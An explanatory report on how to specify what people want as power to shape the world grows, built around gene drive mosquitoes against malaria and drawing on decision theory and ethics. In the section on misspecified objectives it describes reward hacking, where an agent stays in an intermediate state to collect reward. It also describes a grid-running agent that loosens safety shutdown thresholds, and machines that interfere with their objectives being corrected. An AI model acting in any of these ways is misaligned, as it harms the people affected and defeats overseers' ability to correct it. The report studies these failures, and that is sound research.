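# Specifying what people want as the power to shape the world grows

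## The task and its terms

Specifying what people want means stating which outcomes they would prefer, clearly enough for others to act on it. Economists, philosophers and psychologists study these wants, which they mostly call preferences. In this report, the specifier is the person or body that has to write them down, such as a ministry, a survey team, a constitutional convention or an engineer.

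### A decision about mosquitoes

Malaria passes between people through the bites of *Anopheles* mosquitoes. UN News (2025), summarising that year's World Malaria Report, gave 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths for 2024. People have long used nets, insecticide and drainage to control the insects in particular places. Nobody had to decide whether a whole species of mosquito should go on existing as it is, because nobody could do much about it.

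A gene drive could change that. A parent normally passes a given version of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so a change researchers make to a few mosquitoes can spread through a wild population over generations. Target Malaria, a research consortium, describes two ways to use a gene drive against malaria in its briefing *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). One is to reduce the number of malaria-carrying mosquitoes, which is the consortium's own aim, and the other is to stop the parasite from infecting mosquitoes. As of March 2026, nobody had released a gene drive mosquito into the wild; the consortium hoped to run field trials by 2030. For the second approach, *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) describes local mosquitoes, engineered under containment, that strongly inhibit parasites taken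 from infected children.

There are now roughly three possible outcomes. People could leave the mosquitoes alone and carry on with nets, drugs and vaccines as before. There could be far fewer mosquitoes. Or there could be about as many as today, altered so that they no longer carry malaria.

To choose well, a specifier would have to know some biology. Several species of mosquito sustain malaria in Africa, as Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* points out, and much of the advanced work concerns only one of them. But even complete biological knowledge wouldn't settle how the people who live with malaria rank the three outcomes, how strongly they feel, or whether their answers would change if they had better information. Nor would it settle whether anyone else gets a say. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, a joint paper by ethicists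 and biologists, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) would give local people the main voice in most releases of modified organisms. They are less sure about decisions that end a species everywhere, since people far away have also claimed a stake in which species survive.

It can be hard to find out what even a few villages want. In July 2025 regulators in Burkina Faso approved a small release of genetically modified male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. The mosquitoes were released on 11 August, and the government then halted the project. The project said in a statement, which appears in GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *Target Malaria activities suspended in Burkina Faso*, that the communities at the field sites had agreed to the work. The African Centre for Biodiversity, which welcomed the halt, alleged intimidation, false promises and the silencing of communities. A specifier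 could not tell from a signed agreement which account is right, and would have to find out some other way.

### Outcomes and preferences

An outcome is a way the world could turn out, described in as much detail as the choice requires. "Fewer mosquitoes" leaves out too much for most purposes. Kaebnick and colleagues think that a gene drive that crashes the population carries a very slight risk of wiping out the species, and someone who wants fewer mosquitoes may not accept that risk. The description can also include how the outcome came about. If people care whether the villages agreed to a release, then releasing the mosquitoes with their agreement and without it lead to different outcomes, even if the number of mosquitoes ends up the same.

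A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe preferences as evaluations that are subjective (they belong to someone) and comparative. A desire, by contrast, concerns a single thing. "I want the mosquitoes gone" expresses a desire, and a specifier can't learn from it what the speaker would give up to get rid of them.

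The outcomes being compared should be mutually exclusive, or the ranking becomes ambiguous. A person who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that she would rather have only a dog than only a cat. If she already owns a cat, she may mean that she would rather have both animals than just the cat. Asking villagers whether they prefer bed nets to gene drives is ambiguous in the same way, because they could have both.

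People want some things for their own sake (terminal preferences) and other things as a means to something else (instrumental preferences). Philosophers also call these intrinsic and extrinsic preferences. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities has an instrumental preference, and she will probably lose it if she stops believing that.

The distinction matters a good deal for the mosquitoes. Suppose a mother wants them gone because malaria keeps making her children ill, and a conservationist wants the species to survive for its own sake. If the specifier writes down only "gone" and "survive", the two preferences conflict. But the mother's preference is instrumental, and Kaebnick and colleagues note that eliminating malaria requires eradicating only the parasite. The altered mosquitoes might suit both people, though they might not if the conservationist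 also objects to engineered insects or the mother dislikes being bitten. The specifier has to keep asking each person why she wants what she wants until the answer is something she wants for its own sake.

Writers disagree about two more properties of preferences, stability and authority. Stability is how much a preference stays the same across time, circumstances and ways of asking. A villager's preference is unstable if they favour the release in the dry season but oppose it in the rainy season, or if their answer depends on whether the interviewer talks about lives saved or insects killed. Authority is how strongly a person's preference for an outcome counts as a reason to bring it about.

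How stable a wish is does not determine how much authority it has. A man may wish all his life to see his neighbour ruined, and most people would give that wish little or no weight. If a patient withdraws her consent outside the operating theatre, the surgeon should stop, even though she may have changed her mind only a minute ago.

### Rankings and scales

An ordinal ranking gives only the order of outcomes, such as first, second and third. A cardinal scale also gives the distances between them, so we can say how much more a person likes one outcome than another.

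Take a farmer and a teacher in the same village, both invented. Both put altered mosquitoes first, fewer mosquitoes second and mosquitoes left alone third. In symbols, with ≻ for "is preferred to":

altered ≻ fewer ≻ left alone

A utility function represents such a ranking by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so the farmer's ranking can be written as 3, 2, 1 or as 100, 7, 0.

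To find the distances, a specifier needs something more than the order, and the usual device is a lottery. Give the person's best outcome 100 and her worst 0. Then offer her a choice between fewer mosquitoes for certain and a gamble that yields altered mosquitoes with probability *p* and mosquitoes left alone with probability 1 − *p*. Raise or lower *p* until she does not mind which she gets. At that point the certain outcome is worth as much to her as the average value of the gamble:

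*u*(fewer) = *p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 100*p*

The farmer mainly wants malaria to end and does not much care how, so he refuses the gamble until *p* reaches 0.95. The teacher hates thinning out a species and ranks it only just above doing nothing, so the teacher will take the gamble at any *p* over 0.10.

| | Altered | Fewer | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, for both | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Farmer's scale | 100 | 95 | 0 |
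| Teacher's scale | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Now suppose that altering the mosquitoes has a 60 per cent chance of working and otherwise leaves everything as it was, while reducing their numbers is certain to work. The attempt to alter them is worth 60 on each person's scale. Although their rankings are identical, the farmer should prefer the sure reduction (95 against 60) and the teacher should prefer the attempt (60 against 10). So a specifier who has collected only rankings lacks the information needed for decisions that involve risk, as most large decisions do.

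The lottery produces an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which differences can be compared but the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The farmer's 100 and the teacher's 100 therefore need not stand for equal amounts of anything, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add them. The method also mixes how much a person cares about an outcome with how much she dislikes risk. A person who dislikes gambling will require a high *p* even if she cares only mildly about the outcome on offer.

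### Completeness and transitivity

Numbers of either sort can represent a person's preferences exactly only if the preferences are complete and transitive. *A* ≽ *B* means that she considers *A* at least as good as *B*. Completeness requires that for any two outcomes *A* and *B*, either *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A* (or both, in which case she is indifferent). Transitivity requires that if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*. Both conditions are necessary because the ordering of numbers is itself complete and transitive. For a finite list of outcomes they are also sufficient, because we can score each outcome by counting how many on the list it is at least as good as, and these scores will match her ranking.

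Real people's preferences are often incomplete, for different reasons. A villager who has never heard of gene drives has no ranking yet, but might reach a definite one after an afternoon of explanation. Another might think it over and settle on either side, and her present views don't determine which. And a person may never be able to rank some pairs of outcomes, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

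A gap of this kind differs from indifference, though the two are easily confused. One test is to improve one of the options slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two outcomes will take the improved one. Someone who cannot compare pyramids with pandas will still be unable to choose if one option comes with an extra ten dollars. A survey form that offers only a "no preference" box does not record this difference.

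Failures of transitivity are stranger but not hard to produce. A villager might judge each pair of options by whatever stands out in that pair. She prefers reducing the number of mosquitoes to leaving them alone, because of malaria. She prefers altering the mosquitoes to reducing their number, because altering them spares the species. And she prefers leaving them alone to altering them, because she does not want engineered insects around her house for good. Each preference makes sense by itself, but together they form a cycle, so there is no outcome to recommend to her. Whichever of the three is chosen, she prefers another.

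The standard argument that circular preferences are irrational is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, and will pay ten cents for any swap she considers an improvement. A dealer can trade her from *A* to *C* to *B* and back to *A*, leaving her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. Critics can reject either of the argument's two assumptions: that preferences between stamps carry over to combinations of stamps and money in this way, and that some payment is always worth making, however many she has already made. Some failures of transitivity also look innocent. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first has no sugar and each later cup has one more grain than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person who takes her coffee black is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she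 clearly prefers the first to the last. Similarly, people could object to the overall result of a gradual change in the wild without minding any single step.

How much of this structure a specifier needs depends on the decision. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on using public deliberation to steer institutions and AI systems, defines a person's will ambitiously, as her considered preferences across all possible futures. The paper offers this definition as a useful approximation, and nobody could write out all those preferences. Most decisions require far less. A person who has to pick one of five objects, and knows which she likes best, doesn't need to rank the other four.

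### Who already does this work

Health economists specify what people want when they decide how much a treatment is worth. They ask people to compare states of health, sometimes with the kind of lottery described above, and place each state on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Cost-benefit analysts use money as the common unit. They estimate what people would pay for each effect of a project, or accept as compensation for it, and add up the results. People have long disputed whether environmental damage belongs on that scale at all. Drafters of constitutions use words instead of numbers. They write down what a people wants settled in advance and how large a majority is needed to change it, partly on behalf of citizens who are not yet born.

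Developers of AI systems have taken up the same work more recently. A common method is to show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Developers then fit a model that predicts these judgments by scoring each answer, and train the system to give answers that score well. Because the raters supply only comparisons, the distances between scores come from an assumption about how people choose, typically that they agree more often when one answer is much better than the other.

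### The steps

All of these people face much the same series of problems, though few work through them strictly in order, and many go back when a later step reveals a mistake in an earlier one.

1. Weight: decide how much authority preferences should have beside other reasons for acting.
2. Constituency: decide whose preferences to count, which for the mosquitoes could mean a few villages, a country, a continent or everyone.
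3. Asking: put the choice to those people and record their stated preferences, that is, the ones they report in answer to a question.
4. Inferring: work out revealed preferences from what people choose, for instance from what they spend on bed nets.
5. Correcting: allow for ignorance and faulty reasoning, and for hopes that have shrunk to fit what a person can get.
6. Change: settle what to do when preferences shift over time, or when the decision itself will shift them.
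7. Combining: turn many people's preferences into one ranking or one decision, which takes a rule of aggregation that Konya and colleagues call indispensable and decline to choose.
8. Commitment: act, and decide how much to leave open to reversal, as in the plan in Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* to test the antimalarial change without the gene drive first, so that faulty mosquitoes would die out by themselves.

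## Why more power makes errors about wants costlier

A health ministry that has only bed nets and drains can misjudge what villagers want without doing much lasting damage. When it buys nets that people find too hot to sleep under, it can buy a different kind the next year. But if the ministry acts on a similar misjudgement with a gene drive, it may alter a species across a continent before anyone has learned much from the mistake.

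Writers give several reasons to expect mistakes about what people want to do more harm as power grows. Someone can accept one reason and reject the rest, and some have much better support than others.

Konya and colleagues use the energy people command as a proxy for how much they can affect the future, which gives a rough idea of how far power has grown. They estimate that total energy use rose around 20,000-fold, from about 31 petajoules a year among five million people at the start of the Holocene, some 10,000 years ago, to about 600,000 petajoules among eight billion people in 2021. Most of the increase comes from population, which grew 1,600-fold, while energy use per person grew only about twelvefold. But governments and companies control much of the total, so the per-person average understates what one of them can do with a single decision. Energy is also a poor measure of some kinds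 of power, since breeding a cage of gene drive mosquitoes takes hardly any.

### A longer list of options

More power usually means more options. Suppose a specifier scores each option and picks the one with the highest score. The score, or specified value, is meant to match the option's true value, which is how good it really is for the people concerned. Suppose both values follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and have correlation *r*. The scores are perfect if *r* is 1 and useless if *r* is 0.

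Write *E*(*n*) for the average value of the highest of *n* independent draws from that bell curve. The winning option then has an average score of *E*(*n*). An option with score *s* has an average true value of *r* × *s*, so the specifier gets *r* × *E*(*n*) on average. Someone who could see the true values would get *E*(*n*). The difference between them is

shortfall = (1 − *r*) × *E*(*n*)

With *r* at 0.8, which would be a very good specification by most standards, the figures are:

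| Number of options | Best available | What the specifier gets | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 0.97 |

The shortfall triples when the number of options rises from ten to a million, even though the scores are just as accurate. The option that scores highest out of a million usually does so partly because the specifier overrated it. A specifier who takes the winning score at face value will also get less than expected, by the same 0.97.

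People with more options therefore gain more from better specification. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 gains them 0.15 with ten options and 0.49 with a million. Keeping the shortfall at 0.31 with a million options would require an *r* of about 0.94.

But people do much better with the long list (3.89) than with the short one (1.23). The loss from the error is greater only relative to what they could have had, and nobody is worse off for having more options.

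This reassuring result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Suppose the specifier also mistakenly gives a score of 10 to one average option in every 10,000. A list of ten options has a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a blunder, and a list of 1,000 has a chance of about 10 per cent. A list of a million will almost certainly include some. The specifier will then pick one of them and do no better than by choosing at random. So a specifier with a long list has to worry about rare, gross mistakes that someone with a short list could ignore.

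### Goods the specification leaves out

People can also end up worse off than if nobody had acted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out conditions under which this must happen. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine pursues an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

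Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality.

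In an invented example, revenue starts at 2, engagement at 4, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The system's objective counts only revenue and engagement, so it raises them at the expense of the other two. The total can climb to 20, with all four at 5, but the system continues because its objective is still rising. It finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The objective has risen from 6 to about 14.1, but the total has fallen from 18 to about 14.1.

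In this example, the damage stops when the neglected goods reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more general and more severe result. Their main condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If that holds, and a neglected good can fall far enough, then pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever goods the objective includes. Diminishing returns help satisfy the main condition, because each further unit of revenue is worth less to people, while each remaining unit of well-being is worth more as well-being runs low.

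A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) put its theorem more bluntly, saying that the machine can do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The meta-review was favourable overall but included a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

Outside the model, neglected goods don't always compete with the objective. Money a ministry spends on controlling mosquitoes can't also pay midwives, but children without malaria miss less school, even if nobody put schooling in the objective. Side benefits like this are common when people have a lot of malaria and little power to prevent it. They shrink as the ministry prevents more cases. Preventing the last few would take a great deal of money from midwives and add very little schooling.

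A specifier can get a similar result without leaving anything out, by treating an instrumental preference as a terminal one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example built to produce this result. An agent can reach a goal worth a large reward, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. To reach the goal, it passes through an intermediate state that has no value in itself. If the designer mistakenly gives that state one twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent earns the highest average reward by staying there permanently. A ministry that got a little credit every day for the nets in its warehouse, and a lot of credit for each rare season without malaria, would have a similar reason not to hand the nets out. The designer's error is small, and a less capable agent might never have discovered that staying in the intermediate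 state earned more reward.

How much would a specifier have to say for a fixed objective to be safe? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound for objectives that score only outcomes. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen objective may rearrange the world to suit it, and leave almost nothing that people value. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two. To stay above the threshold, the specifier must convey at least this much information about what people want:

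bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about whichever particular outcome is easiest, averaged over the circumstances the agent might face. *D* increases with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The specifier has to divide by *p* because a safe outcome may be unreachable, so the instructions must include enough alternatives.

The bound can be large or small. If *p* is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and a random objective yields 0.01, then *D* is about 2.3 and the bound is 2.3 million bits, a file of roughly 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues consider a much larger case, a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid, where describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and the specifier might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

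The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This does not fit people well, since someone who dislikes a blackout in March will dislike one in April. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that a group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power stays on", which a competent operator can nearly always achieve. But Marklund and colleagues also describe an agent that reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which keeps the power on for a while but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. So broad groups are easier to reach, but they may contain outcomes that people would rank very differently.

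### Where agreement runs out

The table kept *r* at 0.8 throughout, but *r* may well fall as the options become less familiar. Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists say that only the quality of a person's experiences matters. Preference-satisfaction theorists say that what matters is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists say that goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty matter too. As Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) note in *No Easy Eutopia*, the three accounts have similar practical implications today. If a poor family gets better health, better schooling and more money, its members will probably feel better, get more of what they want, and have more time for learning and friends.

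*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of AI, explains why this agreement may not last. People with very different goals agree on health and wealth because both are useful for almost any goal. Once they have about as much of both as they can use, they have to decide what to use them for. If they pursue pleasant experience to the full, they may end up in undifferentiated bliss, with few preferences left to satisfy. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences could think that such a life is getting worse.

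Someone specifying what people want can easily misread their present agreement. She asks a hedonist and an objective-list theorist about malaria, hears the same answer from both, and writes down "health" as something they want for itself. This mistake does no harm for the choices she faces now. Some of the agreement may also be insincere. Forethought points out that people have practical reasons to conform, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

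Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. The comparison holds if they walk in unrelated directions, but they may stay together if the same facts and arguments guide them both. Whether reflection does bring people together is discussed later.

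The earlier sum gives a rough idea of how far *r* would have to fall to do real harm. With ten options and an *r* of 0.8, the specifier gets 1.23. With a million options, she gets more than that as long as *r* stays above about 0.25. So if people disagree moderately about unfamiliar options, they lose much of the benefit of more power, but not all of it.

Disagreement also does more harm when everyone has to live with the same result, as with a shared atmosphere or a wild population of mosquitoes, than when people with rival views can trade or go separate ways. If they can go separate ways, one person can pursue bliss while another pursues scholarship.

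### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and nature on Earth has recovered. Animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

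An "easygoing liberal" would call this about as good as things need to get. She cares mainly that people can live as they wish, and doesn't much mind what they choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such a world could still contain a grave moral flaw that its inhabitants don't notice, or even approve of. They might own digital beings who would be far better off free, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or keep their numbers small when many more people could have had good lives.

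Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could spoil much of the future's value because that value may be roughly the product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If ten factors each score 0.8, their product is only 0.11. For the product to reach even 0.5, the ten factors would have to average about 0.93. In their illustration, each factor takes an independent random value anywhere between 0 and 1. With five such factors, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, which is about 7 per cent of the value at the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48.

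As new technologies give people more power to shape the world, people have more factors to decide, and they can get each one wrong. For example, they can get the diversity of future minds wrong only once they can design minds.

The result depends heavily on the factors being independent, and they probably aren't. Peace, honest government and open debate would tend to raise most of them together. If the five random factors always moved in step, the average value of the future would be 0.17 instead of 0.03. The result also depends on multiplying the factors, but some goods can make up for others. A person with fewer friends and more music may have just as good a life. Moorhouse and MacAskill's best example in favor of multiplying is someone whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression, which can take away much of the value of the rest.

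The liberal can also object to how Moorhouse and MacAskill define value. They define it by gambles, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.11, a 12 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than common-sense utopia for certain. I suspect few people anywhere would take that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitive when value is defined this way.

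Moorhouse and MacAskill defend this claim by considering the ways a moral theory might measure value. If value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use, a splendid civilisation across the whole Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a ceiling and the theory counts good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of bad things in a vast civilisation is enough to ruin the total. Only theories that subtract the bad from the good first and then apply a low ceiling are easygoing, and they find these implausible for other reasons. This is a serious challenge for anyone who wants a theory of the good, but less of a challenge for a specifier trying to record what people want, since a person can consistently value a happy life on one planet almost as highly as the best possible future.

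The product model also can't represent futures that are worse than nothing. If the lowest score on any factor is 0, the worst possible future is merely worthless. But people could spread a great deal of suffering, and then a larger civilisation would be worse than a smaller one. Extending the scale below zero doesn't repair the model, because two negative factors multiply to give a positive number, so a society that was both cruel and oppressive could score as good. This objection applies only to the product model. Later in the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill do consider futures worse than extinction, and find that the choice between a safe option and an ambitious one then depends heavily on how one compares moral theories.

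### Power over what later people want

In each case so far, people's wants stayed the same whatever the specifier did. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worried about power that could change the wants themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the book in an essay about control over future values.

Lewis held that when humanity gains power over nature, some people gain power over others. Earlier generations gain power over later ones because they shape the world and upbringing that later people get. He imagined a generation that could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants into whatever it pleased. A small minority of that generation, whom he called the conditioners, would decide what everyone afterwards valued. Later people might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have settled what people would do with them.

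Parents and teachers have always tried to influence children's values, but Lewis thought the conditioners would have far more power and would no longer believe that the standards they passed on applied to themselves. He called those standards the Tao, a natural moral law that he believed people in most cultures had recognised. He compared older teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

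This undermines the usual check on a specification, asking people whether they like the result. If the specifier made a bad choice and then raised the next generation to approve of it, people would report high satisfaction in a survey and *r* would be close to 1, even though nobody had corrected the choice.

Carlsmith takes the risk seriously but disagrees with much of the argument. He sees some merit in two concerns if morality is objective. The conditioners might lose sight of it and make people into something hollow or grotesque, or they might do the right things while regarding their values as mere preferences. Carlsmith guesses that Lewis would call them tyrants even in the second case, because they would be imposing their will on later people without appealing to a standard that bound both. But he thinks Lewis is unwilling to face the possibility that morality isn't objective, and he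 finds Lewis's claim that treating the human mind as part of nature turns it into mere nature obscure.

Lewis also predicted that conditioners without the Tao would fall back on their own pleasure. That does not follow, because someone can regard kindness as her own preference and still be kind. She may also want her descendants to be free to disagree with her. It seems odd to call a person who uses her power that way a tyrant.

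Letting more people take part also does not solve the whole problem. Carlsmith notes that even if everyone alive voted on the values of the future, they would be a tiny group compared with all the people who came later. Refusing to decide may not solve it either. He discusses a view, which he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that builders of powerful AI systems must shape the systems' values carefully because the easiest defaults would be fatal. Parents are in a milder version of the same position, since a child they decline to teach will still pick up values from somewhere.

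Nobody today has the power of Lewis's conditioners. Schools and governments with strong views about what children should value often fail to instill those values. The more reliably technology can alter desire, the more pressing Lewis's argument becomes.

### Decisions that last

The total harm from an error depends on how long it lasts as well as how bad it is. If one mistake does three times as much harm each year as another and lasts ten times as long, it does thirty times as much harm in total. The effects of a poor choice of bed nets end when the nets wear out, whereas a gene drive that wiped out a species would have permanent effects.

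In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that earlier moralists mostly dealt with acts whose effects were nearby and short-lived. Modern technology has effects that accumulate, reach people who are not yet born, and sometimes cannot be undone. Jonas proposed that people should act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. When the stakes are that high, he thought, they should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a forecast of success.

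People who are not yet born cannot correct a guess about what they will want. By the time they can say what they would have preferred, the option may be gone. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if people settle other star systems, they may quickly divide up nearly all the resources anyone will ever have, perhaps on a first-come, first-served basis. Forethought likewise lists early lock-in among the things that could prevent a very good future even if nearly everyone later came to want it. These cases are speculative, but extinct species and flooded valleys are ordinary examples of options lost to later generations.

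Jonas's rule is harder to apply when waiting also has permanent effects. A ministry that leaves the mosquitoes alone avoids the risk of a bad release, but people go on dying of malaria. If every option comes with a forecast of disaster, giving weight to those forecasts is not enough to choose between them. It is more workable to value keeping options open while also counting the harm done by delay.

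### Whether correction can keep up

People with more power can also do more to find and fix their mistakes. A modern ministry can survey thousands of people by telephone, track mosquito populations by their genes and stop a programme within days. Burkina Faso's government halted its programme soon after the release, though people disagree about whether the mistake was the programme or the decision to halt it.

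Forethought gives further reasons for hope. One is that people can reach rare outcomes by aiming for them. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Another is that many apparent disagreements about values are really about facts, and advanced AI could help people settle those facts and find flaws in their reasoning. But people would have to want this help, and Forethought suspects that many would reject the conclusions they would reach on more reflection and choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians tend to.

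In the earlier calculation, the counterargument is that power may raise *r* as well as the number of options. If the options grow from ten to a million while *r* rises from 0.8 to 0.94, the shortfall does not grow. But nobody can measure *r* in advance for a decision of this kind, because that would require the true values, which the specifier lacks.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that correction can work in their model too. At regular intervals, the person checks the current state and either writes a new objective or switches the machine off. In each new objective, she includes the goods for which a little more resource would make the most difference to her. On the recommendation website, at the invented starting values, those are revenue and engagement quality. So the designers' original objective was good at first, and their mistake was keeping it after all four goods had reached 5.

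They prove that each round of this procedure makes the person better off if four conditions hold. She must know which goods currently matter most to her. The machine must not waste resources, interfere with her changing its objective, or change the world too much between corrections. If the machine might waste resources without limit, the only safe course is to switch it off at once. Repeated corrections can lead to the best outcome if the machine can hold constant everything its objective doesn't mention.

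Marklund and colleagues also find that limited power can be better than either none or a great deal. In their model, however little information the specifier conveys, some objective combined with some low level of optimisation improves on doing nothing, unless the available starting policies are all equally good. They note that people can usually fix any particular failure of an objective once they have found it. But if a single failure is catastrophic, people may not get the chance to fix it.

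In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to step in, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Even if they are entitled to criticise what it does, their criticism may come too late to matter.

The same applies to a slow technology if the people correcting it are even slower. Mosquitoes can produce a new generation in a few weeks, while a ministry may need years to consult villages, hear objections and change a law. Researchers plan to test mosquitoes without a gene drive first, which gives the ministry more time.

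## How much authority preferences have

Before the ministry asks villagers what they want, it has to decide how much weight to give their answers. If a villager wants the mosquitoes gone, her wish may be a reason to act because getting what she wants is good for her. It may only be a sign that she is ill or afraid, in which case the illness or fear is the reason to act. Or it may be her view of what her country ought to do, in which case officials should consider whether she is right.

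Philosophers have argued about this largely through imaginary cases, three of which separate the main positions well. In the first, a man would give up decent food to build a monument to his god. In the second, a sadist enjoys other people's pain. In the third, someone on a train meets a stranger with a disease that is probably fatal, strongly wants him to recover, and then forgets the meeting. The stranger recovers, but the person who met him never finds out.

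### What makes a life go well

The most direct argument for giving preferences authority is that morality is about how well people's lives go, and a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Fehige and Wessels (1998) endorsed this view in the preface to a collection of essays on preferences, but admitted that some people now thought it unsound and old-fashioned.

The view has several strengths. It explains why the same job can suit one sister and make the other miserable, and it doesn't require an official to decide what a good life is. It also explains how something can harm people who never notice it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers someone who strongly wants not to be deceived. If others deceive him and he never finds out, all his experiences may be just as he would have liked, but he hasn't got what he wanted.

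Parfit uses the stranger on the train to object to the simplest version of the view, on which fulfilling any desire benefits the person who has it. Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that a desire is fulfilled in this sense if the thing the person wanted happens, even if they don't feel fulfilled. On this view, the stranger's recovery makes the forgetful passenger's life go better, which Parfit finds implausible.

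Parfit's remedy, which he calls the Success Theory, is to count only desires about one's own life. The boundary is hard to draw. He imagines a father in exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, that isn't bad for the father on this theory, however much he wanted the child to live. But if the children's lives fail because of how he brought them up, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent. Heathwood objects that a team's win seems good for a devoted fan, although the fan's desire was about the team. He thinks nobody has found a generally accepted solution. The same difficulty arises for a villager who wants a mosquito species to survive in a forest she will never visit.

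A preference theorist also has to choose between small wants and large ones. Parfit compares fifty years of excellent life with an endless life that is barely worth living. Suppose a day of the excellent life fulfils desires worth 100 and a day of the dull one fulfils desires worth 1. After 5,000 years, the dull life has the higher total. Parfit would still prefer the fifty years, and he proposes counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. Without that restriction, someone who tries to specify what a person wants by asking about many small wants and adding them up could recommend a life that she would refuse if she considered it as a whole.

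According to hedonists, the stranger's recovery does nothing for the passenger, who never experiences any effect of it. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would give someone a convincing experience of a successful life while she floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

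Hedonists also have to say what pleasures have in common. Quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy don't seem to share a single feeling. Parfit suggests that what pains have in common is that the people who feel them don't want them. People who take certain drugs report that a sensation feels the same but that they no longer dislike it, and we would call such a drug an effective painkiller. If he is right, even a hedonist needs to know people's preferences to measure their pain, though only their preferences about what they are experiencing at the time.

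On an objective-list theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, beauty, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include deception, loss of liberty and sadistic pleasure.

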